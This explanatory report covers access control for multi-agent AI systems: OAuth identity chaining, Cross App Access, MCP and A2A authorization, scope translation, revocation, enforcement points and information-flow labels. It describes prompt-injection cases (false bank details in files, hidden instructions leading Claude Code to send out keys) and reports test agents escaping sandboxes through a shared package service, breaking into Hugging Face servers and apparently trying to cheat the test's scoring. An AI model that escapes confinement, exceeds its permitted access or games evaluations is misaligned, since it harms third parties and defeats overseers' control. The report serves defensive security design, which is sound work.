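The same problem arises with payments. Suppose a malicious file gives a false bank account for a real supplier, and the orchestrator pays a real invoice of €1,900 into it. The payment fits the analyst's stated purpose, because she asked the agents to reconcile the invoices and approved payments of up to €2,000 to existing suppliers. The orchestrator may be trying to pay the right company. If so, even a perfect judge of its intent would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the account number. A rule against using account numbers from outsiders' files would stop the payment without any need to judge intent.

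A language model that judges intent from everything the agent has read has the same problem as a model that chooses permissions, because text that misleads the agent may mislead the judge too. This is more dangerous if the judge can grant access, since a successful attack then gives the agent new authority. If the judge can only refuse access, an attacker who misleads it gets no further than they would without a judge. They could still make it refuse legitimate payments and delay the reconciliation, but the company can correct a delay more easily than a theft.

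The principle that context may only restrict permissions has a drawback, because every permission an agent might need has to be in D from the start, or the agent has to stop and ask someone who can grant it. If the company makes D wide to avoid these interruptions, it relies on monitors to detect problems and narrow E(t) in time. When the monitors miss an event, the agent keeps every permission in D.

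A declaration of intent can also widen what agents may do. Muruaga states that declared intent "only restricts, never widens", which is true of individual actions, but a declaration that explicitly authorises both actions in a forbidden pair lifts the ban on combining them. For example, an analyst who declares that the agent should read confidential records and email a summary to an auditor permits a combination that would otherwise be forbidden. This is defensible, because the declaration exists before the agents read any untrusted text and the language model can't change it. But the company has to control who may write the declaration, since that person can permit such combinations.

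The critics are right that a valid credential isn't enough, but NIST's 2020 text already advised against checking credentials alone. For the reconciliation, it is safer to fix the purpose before the run and to block or pause payments based on anything learned during it, including what a language model flags as suspicious. If the agents need more authority at two in the morning, a person with the right to grant it should do so.

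## Carrying delegated access into another organisation's systems

The checker reads supplier records that belong to the logistics partner, which has its own authorization server and policy decision point. The partner doesn't know the analyst or the checker, and it can't see what the company's monitors report during the night. If a scanner finds at 01:11 that the checker has been compromised, the partner's systems will keep answering the checker until somebody notifies the partner or the checker's access expires.

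NIST's 2020 text gives an example of collaboration between two enterprises, in which one runs a database and some employees of the other need data from it. The first enterprise can create accounts that give these employees access only to that data, but NIST warns that such accounts quickly become difficult to manage. Alternatively, both enterprises can join a federated identity system, in which each accepts identities the other has established. This is faster to set up if the enforcement points on both sides can authenticate members of the federation.

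Special accounts suit short-lived agents even less than they suit employees, and the company would have another long-lived password to protect. Federation avoids that, but NIST's example covers only identifying people, not how much of a person's authority an agent two steps down the chain should have.

NIST applies its tenets to collaboration with partner organisations but concedes that an organisation "cannot impose internal policies on external actors". The company can't make the partner recheck access every ten minutes, nor can the partner make the company run each sub-agent in a separate process. Each can only negotiate such terms and refuse requests if the other doesn't agree. They also see little of each other's systems. NIST considers web portals a flexible choice for joint projects, but notes that the host can inspect a visiting device only when it connects. Similarly, the partner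 can see only the requests the checker sends.

South found in 2025 that OAuth works well for agents within one trust domain while the user is present, but may fall short when the work crosses domains, runs without the user or is highly autonomous. All three conditions apply to the reconciliation.

### From the checker to the partner's records

The checker can't simply send its own token to the partner, because the partner's supplier system has no reason to accept tokens from the company's authorization server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a way to convert one into the other. The checker first gets an authorization grant, a signed statement that it can trade for an access token at the partner's authorization server. The process has six steps:

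1. The checker looks up the address of the partner's authorization server, either in a fixed list or in information that the supplier system publishes.
2. The checker asks the company's authorization server to exchange its token for a grant addressed to the partner's server.
3. The company's server checks the request against its own policy and signs the grant.
4. The checker presents the grant to the partner's server.
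5. The partner's server verifies the signature with the company's public key, applies its own policy and either refuses or issues an access token.
6. The checker uses this token at the supplier system.

In the reconciliation, the three credentials might look like this:

| | Checker's token at home | Grant | Token from the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Company's server | Company's server | Partner's server |
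| Where it works | Company's systems | Partner's authorization server | Partner's supplier system |
| User | analyst | finance-1138 | finance-1138 |
| Scope | suppliers:read | vendor.view | vendor.view |
| Lifetime | Ten minutes | One minute | Ten minutes |

The partner must refuse the grant if it can't identify the user named in it. The analyst therefore needs an identity at the partner, and either server may translate the name her company uses for her into the one the partner uses. The company could register her in advance as finance-1138. Or the two organisations could agree on one identity for the whole finance department, but then the partner couldn't distinguish the analyst from her colleagues.

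Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend that each grant name only one authorization server. If the company's grant also named a customs broker's server, the logistics partner could present the grant there and act in the company's name.

The grant is a bearer token, but the partner can make a stolen copy less useful by accepting each grant only once, requiring a short lifetime and making the checker prove its identity. The company's server should also confirm that the checker is entitled to use the token it offers for exchange. Otherwise, someone who stole that token could use it to move laterally from the company into the partner's systems.

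An agent can't easily prove its identity to a partner that has never registered it. Instead, the company's authorization server can present the grant and pass the resulting token to the checker, so the partner has to recognise only one server. The token should still work only with the checker's private key, which the company's server doesn't have. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest that the company's server verify that the checker holds this key and include a reference to the matching public key in the grant. The partner then binds its token to that public key. The same idea could help bind a token to the reader's key inside the company when the orchestrator requests the token for the reader.

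The parser can skip all of this if the checker gives it only the file's contents, because it then never holds a credential for the partner's systems.

Identity chaining is close to becoming a standard. By October 2026, the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues had reached the publication queue of the IETF, which develops internet standards, with an intended status of Proposed Standard. According to the IETF's summary, the draft has strong support and many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source identity server.

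### Cross App Access

Identity chaining leaves many details open so that it can suit different situations. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) fills in these details for a common case, in which two applications already use the same identity provider for single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once and then use several applications. This pattern is called Cross App Access.

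When the analyst logs in, the identity provider gives the application a signed statement of who she is. The application exchanges this statement for a grant and presents the grant to the other application's authorization server. Nobody has to click through a consent screen, because the company's administrators have set the policy at the identity provider. The other application still decides what access to give and may allow fewer scopes than the grant contains. Its response must list the scopes it allowed.

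This would work for the reconciliation if the company's staff already log in to the partner's supplier portal through the company's identity provider. Otherwise, the two companies would have to set up single sign-on first. The partner could then let its server create an account for the analyst the first time a valid grant names her.

An overnight run can still be interrupted. If the analyst's login statement expires, the orchestrator's software can use a refresh token from the identity provider to get a new one. But the identity provider may require a stronger or more recent login before it issues a grant, and the application then has to send the user back to the login page. Because the analyst is asleep, the supplier check would stop until morning.

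Cross App Access also doesn't yet have rules for identifying the agent. A request may include a token for the acting party, but Parecki and colleagues leave the server's handling of that token to future extensions. They warn that a program could combine a valid user's token with an unrelated or less trusted agent's token and get a grant that overstates the agent's authority. The grant does identify the application registered with the partner, and the partner must check that this application is the one presenting it. If the company registers its whole reconciliation system as one application, the partner can't tell from that check whether the checker or the orchestrator is calling.

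Cross App Access is at an earlier stage than identity chaining. Version 04, from May 2026, is a working-group draft due to expire on 22 November. Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, the documentation for a software library, already refers to version 06. A company that adopts Cross App Access now should expect some details to change.

### Transaction tokens

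A request often passes through several services after it arrives. When the checker asks for a supplier's record, the partner's public interface might call a search service, which calls a database service, which calls a document store. If the partner forwarded the checker's access token to all of them, each service would hold a token that the public interface accepts.

Transaction tokens, which the IETF's OAuth working group has been developing separately, avoid this. The first service exchanges the incoming access token for a short-lived signed token that covers one transaction and states who requested it, its purpose and details such as the supplier number. Each service passes this token to the next and can check its own work against it. If the token specifies supplier 4471, an intruder in the search service can't use it to request supplier 4472's record, as long as the document store checks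 the number.

Transaction tokens are for use within a single trust domain. The company and the partner can each use them between their own services, but the company's token has no authority at the partner. To pass access between them, the two companies need identity chaining or something similar, and the partner then creates a new transaction token for its internal calls. The partner decides which details from the grant to copy into the new token, and any restriction its server drops won't reach the document store.

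### What MCP and A2A require

The partner might offer its records to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Authorization is optional in the June and November 2025 versions of MCP. If a server reached over the web uses it, the server must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not forward an agent's token to another service. Forwarding is risky because the receiving service couldn't distinguish the agent from the MCP server and might skip checks that apply to only one of them.

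Under this rule, the partner's MCP server needs a separate credential for the supplier database behind it. South notes that MCP hadn't fully standardised how the server should get one, and that companies often wrote their own solutions. The easiest is a service account that can read the records of all the partner's customers. The database would then accept every query, and only the MCP server's code would keep the checker from reading another customer's records. A flaw in that code would make the server a confused deputy, even though both companies had followed the rule about tokens. It would be safer to exchange the checker's token for a narrower one at the partner's authorization server, because the database could then enforce the limit too.

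MCP also has to handle agents that aren't yet registered with a server. Its earlier approach let any program register itself and receive credentials. South calls this a critical flaw because it produces a large number of anonymous clients. In the November 2025 version, the preferred method is to identify a program by a web address where its developer publishes a description of it. Parecki and colleagues point out that these identifiers are the same everywhere, so an identity provider no longer has to record a different one for each partner. The address shows who controls the program, but the partner still has to decide whether to trust that organisation.

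Instead of a database, the partner could offer its own agent that answers questions about suppliers. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, covers this kind of communication. An agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills and the login methods it accepts. In version 0.3, the server must authenticate every request, but the protocol lets implementers decide how the calling agent gets its credentials and what the server allows it to do. If the partner's agent needs further authorization during a task, it can pause the task and report that it is waiting.

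Zhou and Zhang observe that the two protocols standardise authentication between endpoints and coarse scopes, while other systems are needed to tie authority to specific operations. This division is reasonable for a communication protocol, but a company that asks a supplier whether it "supports MCP" or "supports A2A" learns very little about how that supplier limits an agent's access. The company also can't see whether the supplier's agent starts sub-agents or what permissions they inherit.

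### Scopes that don't translate

Inside the company, suppliers:read has one meaning. The partner has never heard of it and uses its own scopes. Suppose the partner offers two:

| Partner's scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| vendor.view | Reading names, addresses and bank details |
| vendor.manage | Everything in vendor.view, plus opening attachments and changing records |

The checker has to open attachments, so vendor.view isn't enough. If the company translates suppliers:read into vendor.manage, the checker can change bank details, a right the company deliberately withheld. The company's own logs would still show the checker as having only read access.

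A translation f is safe if the partner's scope permits nothing beyond what the company intended:

Ops(f(s)) ⊆ Intended(s)

Here s is the company's permission, f(s) is the partner's scope for it, Ops gives the operations that this scope permits, and Intended(s) is the set of operations the company wanted to allow. In the example, vendor.view is safe but doesn't give access to the attachments, while vendor.manage does but is unsafe because it also allows writes. No mapping can solve this, because the partner hasn't divided its permissions finely enough. Either the partner has to create a scope for reading records with their attachments, or the company has to block write requests before they leave its network.

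Schwenkschuster and colleagues require the home server to verify that a requested scope doesn't exceed the scope of the token offered for exchange. In their example, a developer needs only read access, so the server removes the write and admin rights from the grant. This is easy if both companies use the same terms for access rights. Otherwise, the server needs a translation table, which the draft doesn't define. The draft only advises both sides to agree on what the claims mean.

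Structured permissions can narrow the gap. Cross App Access can carry the detailed fields of a Rich Authorization Request, so the grant could specify reading, attachments and supplier 4471. The partner's server may change or omit these details, but it must report what it granted, so software on the company's side can compare that with the request and discard a token that is too broad. The checker shouldn't make this comparison itself, since a misled checker might accept the extra access.

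Zhou and Zhang add that permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next. The partner's consent for the checker to read a record doesn't cover what the checker reveals by asking for it. If the checker sends a list of disputed invoices for the partner's agent to compare, the company has disclosed which suppliers it is arguing with. The partner can't authorise that disclosure on the company's behalf, so the company needs its own rule about what the checker may send.

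### How much of the chain to reveal

The partner organisation would want to see the whole delegation chain so it can refuse requests that came through an agent it distrusts. But identity chaining lets both organisations' authorisation servers add, change or remove claims, so part of the chain may be missing when the request reaches the partner.

An organisation should leave out some of this information when it passes delegated access to another. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that sends a payment request to an outside gateway. The bank knows that the customer has a premium account and a transaction limit of $10,000. The gateway needs the limit to make its decision but not the account type, so the bank leaves the account type out. A full delegation chain from the reconciliation would similarly reveal to the partner who works in the finance department and how the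 company divides its work among agents.

Parecki and colleagues warn that a server which publishes a list of the organisations it trusts may reveal its business relationships before anyone sends a request. They prohibit such lists in the public information about Cross App Access and allow a server to answer queries about a particular issuer only from authenticated programs.

A pseudonym is a sensible compromise for the analyst. The name finance-1138 lets the partner recognise the same person across several nights, limit her agents' requests and block them. Only the company knows who finance-1138 is. The company could use another pseudonym for the checker. If something goes wrong, the partner can ask the company to identify both, but has to rely on the company to answer honestly.

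The delegation history becomes less reliable with each further organisation involved. If the logistics partner needs data from a customs broker to answer the checker, the company's grant won't work there. Parecki and colleagues require either a new grant for each further authorization server, from an identity provider that the server trusts, or some other mechanism. The broker may then see only the logistics partner as the source of the request. Several of the 2026 drafts propose signed records of earlier delegations, which the broker could use to verify those steps, but only if the company were willing to reveal them to a business it has no contract with.

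### Revocation that stops at the border

When the company withdraws the checker's access, its authorization server stops issuing grants. The partner's server doesn't automatically learn of this. Suppose a grant lasts for time G and the partner's access token lasts for time L. The checker could receive a grant just before the withdrawal and redeem it just before it expires, so its access could continue for up to

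G + L

The values printed as examples in the two drafts give very different results:

| Source of the example values | Grant | Access token | Longest access after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Parecki and colleagues | 1,000 seconds | 24 hours | 24 hours and 17 minutes |

Neither draft recommends these lifetimes, but developers often copy examples. With the second set of values, a withdrawal at 01:11 might not take full effect until 01:28 the following night.

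A refresh token from the partner would be worse, since the checker could use it to get new access tokens without returning to the company. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise against issuing one for this reason, and because it adds another credential to protect. They don't forbid it, so the company should ask the partner whether its server issues refresh tokens to outside agents.

The company could also send the partner a security signal, as it does to its own services. The partner would have to accept these signals, know which of its tokens they affect and agree to act on them. It may hesitate to let an outsider's messages interrupt its systems, but a message that only ends the company's own access carries little risk. Signals from the partner would help too. If the partner reports that the checker is requesting an unusual number of records, the company can investigate before the checker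 does any damage in the company's own systems.

### Who is responsible

Suppose the partner accepted vendor.manage as the translation of suppliers:read, and a misled checker changed the bank details of 30 suppliers. The company's log would show that it authorised reading, while the partner's log would show a valid grant, a valid token and 30 permitted changes. Both logs would be accurate, but neither would establish who should cover the payments sent to the wrong accounts.

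The protocols can help establish the facts. Parecki and colleagues require each grant to have a unique identifier, so if both companies record it, an investigator can match the partner's 30 changes to the company's request. Responsibility depends on what the companies agreed. They would be wise to put the table of scope translations in their contract, along with the maximum token lifetime, the time allowed for acting on a withdrawal and how long each side must keep its logs. Without the table, each company could reasonably claim that the other misunderstood the scope.

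### Three ways to establish trust

In a bilateral federation, two organisations exchange keys and agree on identities, scopes and procedures. This works best for two companies that do a lot of business with each other, because they can define precisely the permissions they need. But it scales badly, since connecting each of 20 companies to every other would take 190 agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2). South fears that if vendors also invent their own systems for agent identity, developers will have to keep building one-off integrations, each with different weaknesses.

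A shared authority needs only one agreement per member, or 20 in this case. The authority might be an identity provider that all the members trust or an industry body that operates one. It is most useful when many organisations need similar access, such as carriers that all read the same shipping documents, because the authority can then also define common scopes. Members can still refuse individual requests. However, an attacker who stole the authority's signing key could create grants in the name of any member, and an outage could stop agents at all 20 companies.

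With decentralised credentials, an agent carries signed statements from one or more issuers and presents them to a recipient, who can check the signatures without contacting the issuers. This is most attractive when two organisations have never dealt with each other. Suppose the checker needs a delivery record from a foreign carrier. One credential, from a business register, could show that the company exists, and another, signed by the company, could show that the checker works for it. On that basis, the carrier could reasonably let the checker see the status of a delivery, though for bank details I would want a contract as well. The carrier still has to decide which registers to trust and what a stranger's agent may read. Unless the credentials expire quickly, it also needs a way to find out whether the issuer has withdrawn them.

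The reconciliation involves one partner and recurs every month, so a bilateral federation fits best. The partner would create a read-only scope that includes attachments, accept each grant once, and issue ten-minute tokens without refresh tokens. Every ten minutes, the checker would need a new grant, valid for one minute. The company could refuse any of these grants, and a withdrawal would take full effect at the partner within 11 minutes.

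## Where access is enforced and what enforcement misses

The ten-minute tokens agreed with the partner do not protect the supplier records if the checker can reach them by a route where no component verifies tokens. Narrow scopes, expiry times and revocations likewise take effect only where a component checks requests against them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, Nvidia and several universities, defines the security engineering term "complete mediation" as a rule that every request crossing a security boundary must pass a reference monitor. The monitor permits or rejects each request according to a policy, so in NIST's terms it combines the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The paper treats the model as untrusted, whether a bad request comes from an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned goal, so the agent must not control the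 monitor or its policy. A company can spread the monitor over several places, as long as together they cover every action.

Even a careful developer can miscount the paths that need checks. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a tool gateway in the core of an operating system for agents. Its author first claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system had a check, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, only 43 of which had one.

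### Six places for a check

Suppose the orchestrator pays a supplier €1,900. The company could check this payment in several places, but each one has different information.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing reliably, since the model decides whether to follow the rule | Any action the model takes anyway |
| Agent framework | The agent, the tool, the amount and the conversation so far | What the tool does after it starts |
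| Tool gateway | The caller, the tool and the amount | Undeclared side effects, and actions that bypass the gateway |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | The amount, if the connection is encrypted |
| Network exit | The destination, and the content if the company can decrypt it | Local actions, and what the destination does next |
| Payment system | The token, the amount and the account | The agent's earlier actions elsewhere |

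A prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't enforce anything. In preliminary experiments after a security incident, OpenAI found that using the software and instructions from OpenAI's coding product could reduce a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during a hacking test to less than 1% of its original level. A company with thousands of agents still needs a barrier for the remaining cases.

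The agent framework, the program around the model, has the most context, but its checks can be patchy. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line agents already in use and found boundaries that one agent enforced and another did not. A process could also keep running after the agent's software had reported the process stopped.

Approval prompts have a similar flaw. In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only one branch of the work, and an action in a parallel branch could still go ahead. For example, the orchestrator might ask the analyst to approve a payment while a parallel branch marks the invoice as paid. If she refused the payment, the invoice would still be marked as paid.

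In tests with live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It should be rarer in everyday use, because the models made their changes one at a time on a more natural set of customer-service tasks. Khan built an external gate that held back parallel actions until the person decided, which added about one millisecond per change. The gate blocked every violation in the tests, provided that every action passed through it.

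A tool gateway enforces access when an agent calls a tool. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) compares it with the system call, the only permitted way for an ordinary program to request something from the operating system. A system call has well-defined effects, whereas a tool usually comes with an everyday-language description that may omit some of its effects. The paper recommends classifying tool calls by whether they can be reversed or compensated for, and requiring higher authorisation for irreversible ones.

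Zhou and Zhang propose more detailed "effect contracts", which list the resources a tool may use, the data it may send and to which recipients, and the changes it may make. These contracts have to be updated when tools change. If a supplier updates a tool so that it forwards data to an outside service, its name and arguments may stay the same, and the gateway would keep allowing calls under the outdated contract.

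An operating-system sandbox also covers code that the agent writes and runs, which never reaches the gateway. But the sandbox works at a lower level than the company's policy. It can allow or block a connection to the payment system, but if the connection is encrypted, it can't tell a €19 payment from a €19,000 one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch the semantic gap.

Sandboxes have bugs and configuration errors too. Rashidi reports that capable models could find and exploit known kinds of weakness in SandboxEscapeBench, a test that uses deliberately weakened containers. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The contest's rules excluded attacks that only persuaded a model to produce forbidden text.

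A check at the network exit can catch actions that a framework misses. ceLLMate, a system for agents that use web browsers, intercepts requests to websites because an agent can change a site only by sending it a request. Someone then has to work out which requests make up a purchase and which only load a page.

The best place to enforce payment limits is the resource itself, because every request must reach it, whatever the route. Rashidi found that researchers had almost never tested isolation and access control against each other on a common benchmark, so there is little evidence for a general ranking. For the reconciliation, the company could sensibly combine a payment system that checks the amount and account with a sandbox that blocks all connections except those the agents need. It can't add a check inside the logistics partner's systems, so it would need a gateway on its own side to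 control access to them.

### Keeping credentials away from agents

An agent that holds a reusable credential can take it to any service that accepts it, including one with weaker checks. Credential custody avoids this by giving the secret to a broker, a separate program that performs approved operations for the agent. Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope and Red Hat's demonstration both keep credentials outside the agent. A system called SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang describe, goes further by tying the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. For a payment, it would work roughly like this:

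1. The orchestrator asks the broker to pay €1,840 to a particular supplier's account for a particular invoice.
2. The broker verifies the orchestrator's identity and compares the request with the operation that the analyst approved.
3. If they match, the broker makes the payment with its own copy of the credential.
4. The orchestrator receives the result, but never the credential.

A malicious file can't make the orchestrator reveal a secret it doesn't have, and that secret won't appear in the orchestrator's logs. The file can still make the orchestrator request a bad payment, and a broker that approves every request becomes a confused deputy.

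The broker often has to enforce limits that the credential can't express. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system translates it into a credential to send any mail. The mail service would then accept a message to Bob with different contents, because the credential allows it. A broker could compare the recipient and the text with the policy before using the credential.

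Developers have to describe every operation the broker may perform, which is manageable for payments but hard for a command line, where one command can do almost anything. The broker also has to run all night, or the agents can't work. The payment system may record only the broker's name, so the broker has to pass on the identities of the agent and the user or keep its own reliable log.

The biggest drawback of a broker is that it collects many secrets in one place, as Drift's cloud environment did before the Salesloft theft. A company can limit the damage by running separate brokers, so that the payments broker can't read supplier records, and by giving each broker credentials that expire. The broker's own access still needs all the limits the company would otherwise have placed on the agents.

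### After a permitted read

None of these checks governs what an agent does with data it was allowed to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a yes-or-no gate. Once the reader has opened an invoice, the invoice service cannot control the summary the reader writes from it.

In a real case described in the paper, a researcher showed that instructions hidden in a code file could make Claude Code read secret keys and send them to an outsider. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one, so both reading the keys and sending them were permitted.

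Several agents can produce the same result together. The reader holds invoices:read and can't contact anyone outside the company. The checker holds suppliers:read and exchanges messages with the logistics partner, but it can't open invoices. If the reader saves its notes in a shared folder, the checker can copy invoice details into a question to the partner. Messages between the agents or a shared memory would also work. Neither agent exceeds its scope, and the checker's transitive reach doesn't grow, because it gains information, not permissions. A ban on combining these actions would work only if the company counted both agents' actions together.

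### Tracking information with labels

Information-flow control, the method behind Fides and its data labels, is designed for this problem. Each label carries over to everything that an agent derives from the data. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people or organisations that may read the data and t is a level of trust. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

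(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only those allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy piece. A label on the result records these limits and determines where the data can go. Under a rule that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls "permitted flow", a tool may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

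The checker's label would change during the night as follows:

| What the checker has read | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier record | Company, partner | Trusted |
| The parser's report on the attached file | Company, partner | Suspicious |
| The reader's notes on the invoices | Company | Suspicious |

After the checker reads the notes, the system blocks the checker's messages to the partner, because the partner isn't allowed to read the invoices. This prevents the leak even though nobody listed this combination of actions in advance.

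The system also blocks harmless questions about other suppliers. A language model mixes everything in its context, so nobody can yet tell reliably which parts of the input affected a particular message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. The restrictions also spread, which researchers call label creep. When the orchestrator reads the checker's report, its own context becomes untrusted, and if payments require trusted data, it can't pay anyone for the rest of the night.

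Information-flow control can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *SPA* (2026) measured this effect on AgentDojo with an agent that plans each request before it receives any tool results. Adding the control lowered the completion rate from 52.6% to 27.8% for single requests and from 60.8% to 33.0% for series of related requests, a drop of nearly half in both cases. Muruaga's bans on combined actions reduced task completion less on the same benchmark, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

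Rearranging the agents slightly reduces the spread of sensitive data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or came after the agent had already been exposed to some. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through an orchestrator raised this share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout, in which agents that needed each other's results communicated directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread.

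Direct communication has drawbacks too. The company has to monitor every connection, and the number of connections grows much faster than the number of agents. Each connection is also another path for a malicious instruction. Gregory and colleagues found that no arrangement prevented label creep altogether. They ran no language model and used the share of sensitive calls as a stand-in for lost work, so their simulation can't be used to predict how many invoices would go unpaid.

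Another remedy is to have a temporary agent read the untrusted data. In an older design, the model that reads this data has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a sub-agent use tools but restricts it once it has read untrusted data. Kravchenko and colleagues use a disposable branch of the agent, which takes on the restrictive label and can return only certain permitted values. For example, the parser could answer only "amount matches" or "amount differs", and the orchestrator's label would not change. A misled parser could still give the wrong answer.

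This system completed between 64.2% and 91% of the work on two sets of synthetic tasks, and Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. The true success rate of the same attacks could still be as high as about 0.2%, and new attacks might do better. The corresponding author also works for a software vendor, so an independent test would be useful.

Some tasks need an exception to the labels. For example, the checker may have to tell the partner the number and amount of a disputed invoice. Releasing restricted data like this is called declassification, and someone other than the agent has to authorise it. Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to one exact call, so permission to disclose one invoice doesn't extend to another.

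### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Labels don't help on a channel that nobody tracks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate used such a channel to coordinate an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. A research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release carried out most of the activity. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. Because they sometimes needed to install software, OpenAI let them use an internal package service that fetched programs from the internet.

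METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened between 7 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mainly through the package service, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures are approximate. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, and their data was incomplete. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

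No outsider directed the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Under either explanation, a filter for malicious instructions from outsiders would have found nothing at the start.

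OpenAI had relied on several boundaries that its systems didn't fully enforce:

| Boundary | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Agents can't communicate with each other | They had separate sandboxes but shared a package service that didn't keep its users apart |
| Agents can't use the internet | The sandboxes blocked direct connections, but the package service had internet access of its own |
| Agents can only install packages | Many of them shared one credential until early July, and flaws in the service let some gain administrator rights |

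Once outside, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Using these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Short-lived credentials might well have expired before the agents found them. Later in July, agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and obtained tokens for the service that stored the company's secrets. A credential broker carries the same risk because it concentrates access in one service.

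An internal team had already noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the known flaw. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The repairs had closed particular routes, but the agents still shared a service that connected to the outside.

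*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident shows incomplete mediation and excessive privilege. It rejects some critics' argument that confinement is useless because a sufficiently capable agent will always find a way out. Its explanation is convincing for the shared service, because OpenAI had deliberately given the service internet access, but less so for the software flaws, some of which nobody had known about. A company can't put a check on a path it doesn't know exists, so it needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first.

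In line with this reasoning, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation. High-risk work may not reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a controlled cache that some tasks need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still use.

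OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true of this incident, but OpenAI improved its detection after studying what these agents had done, and the next group may behave differently.
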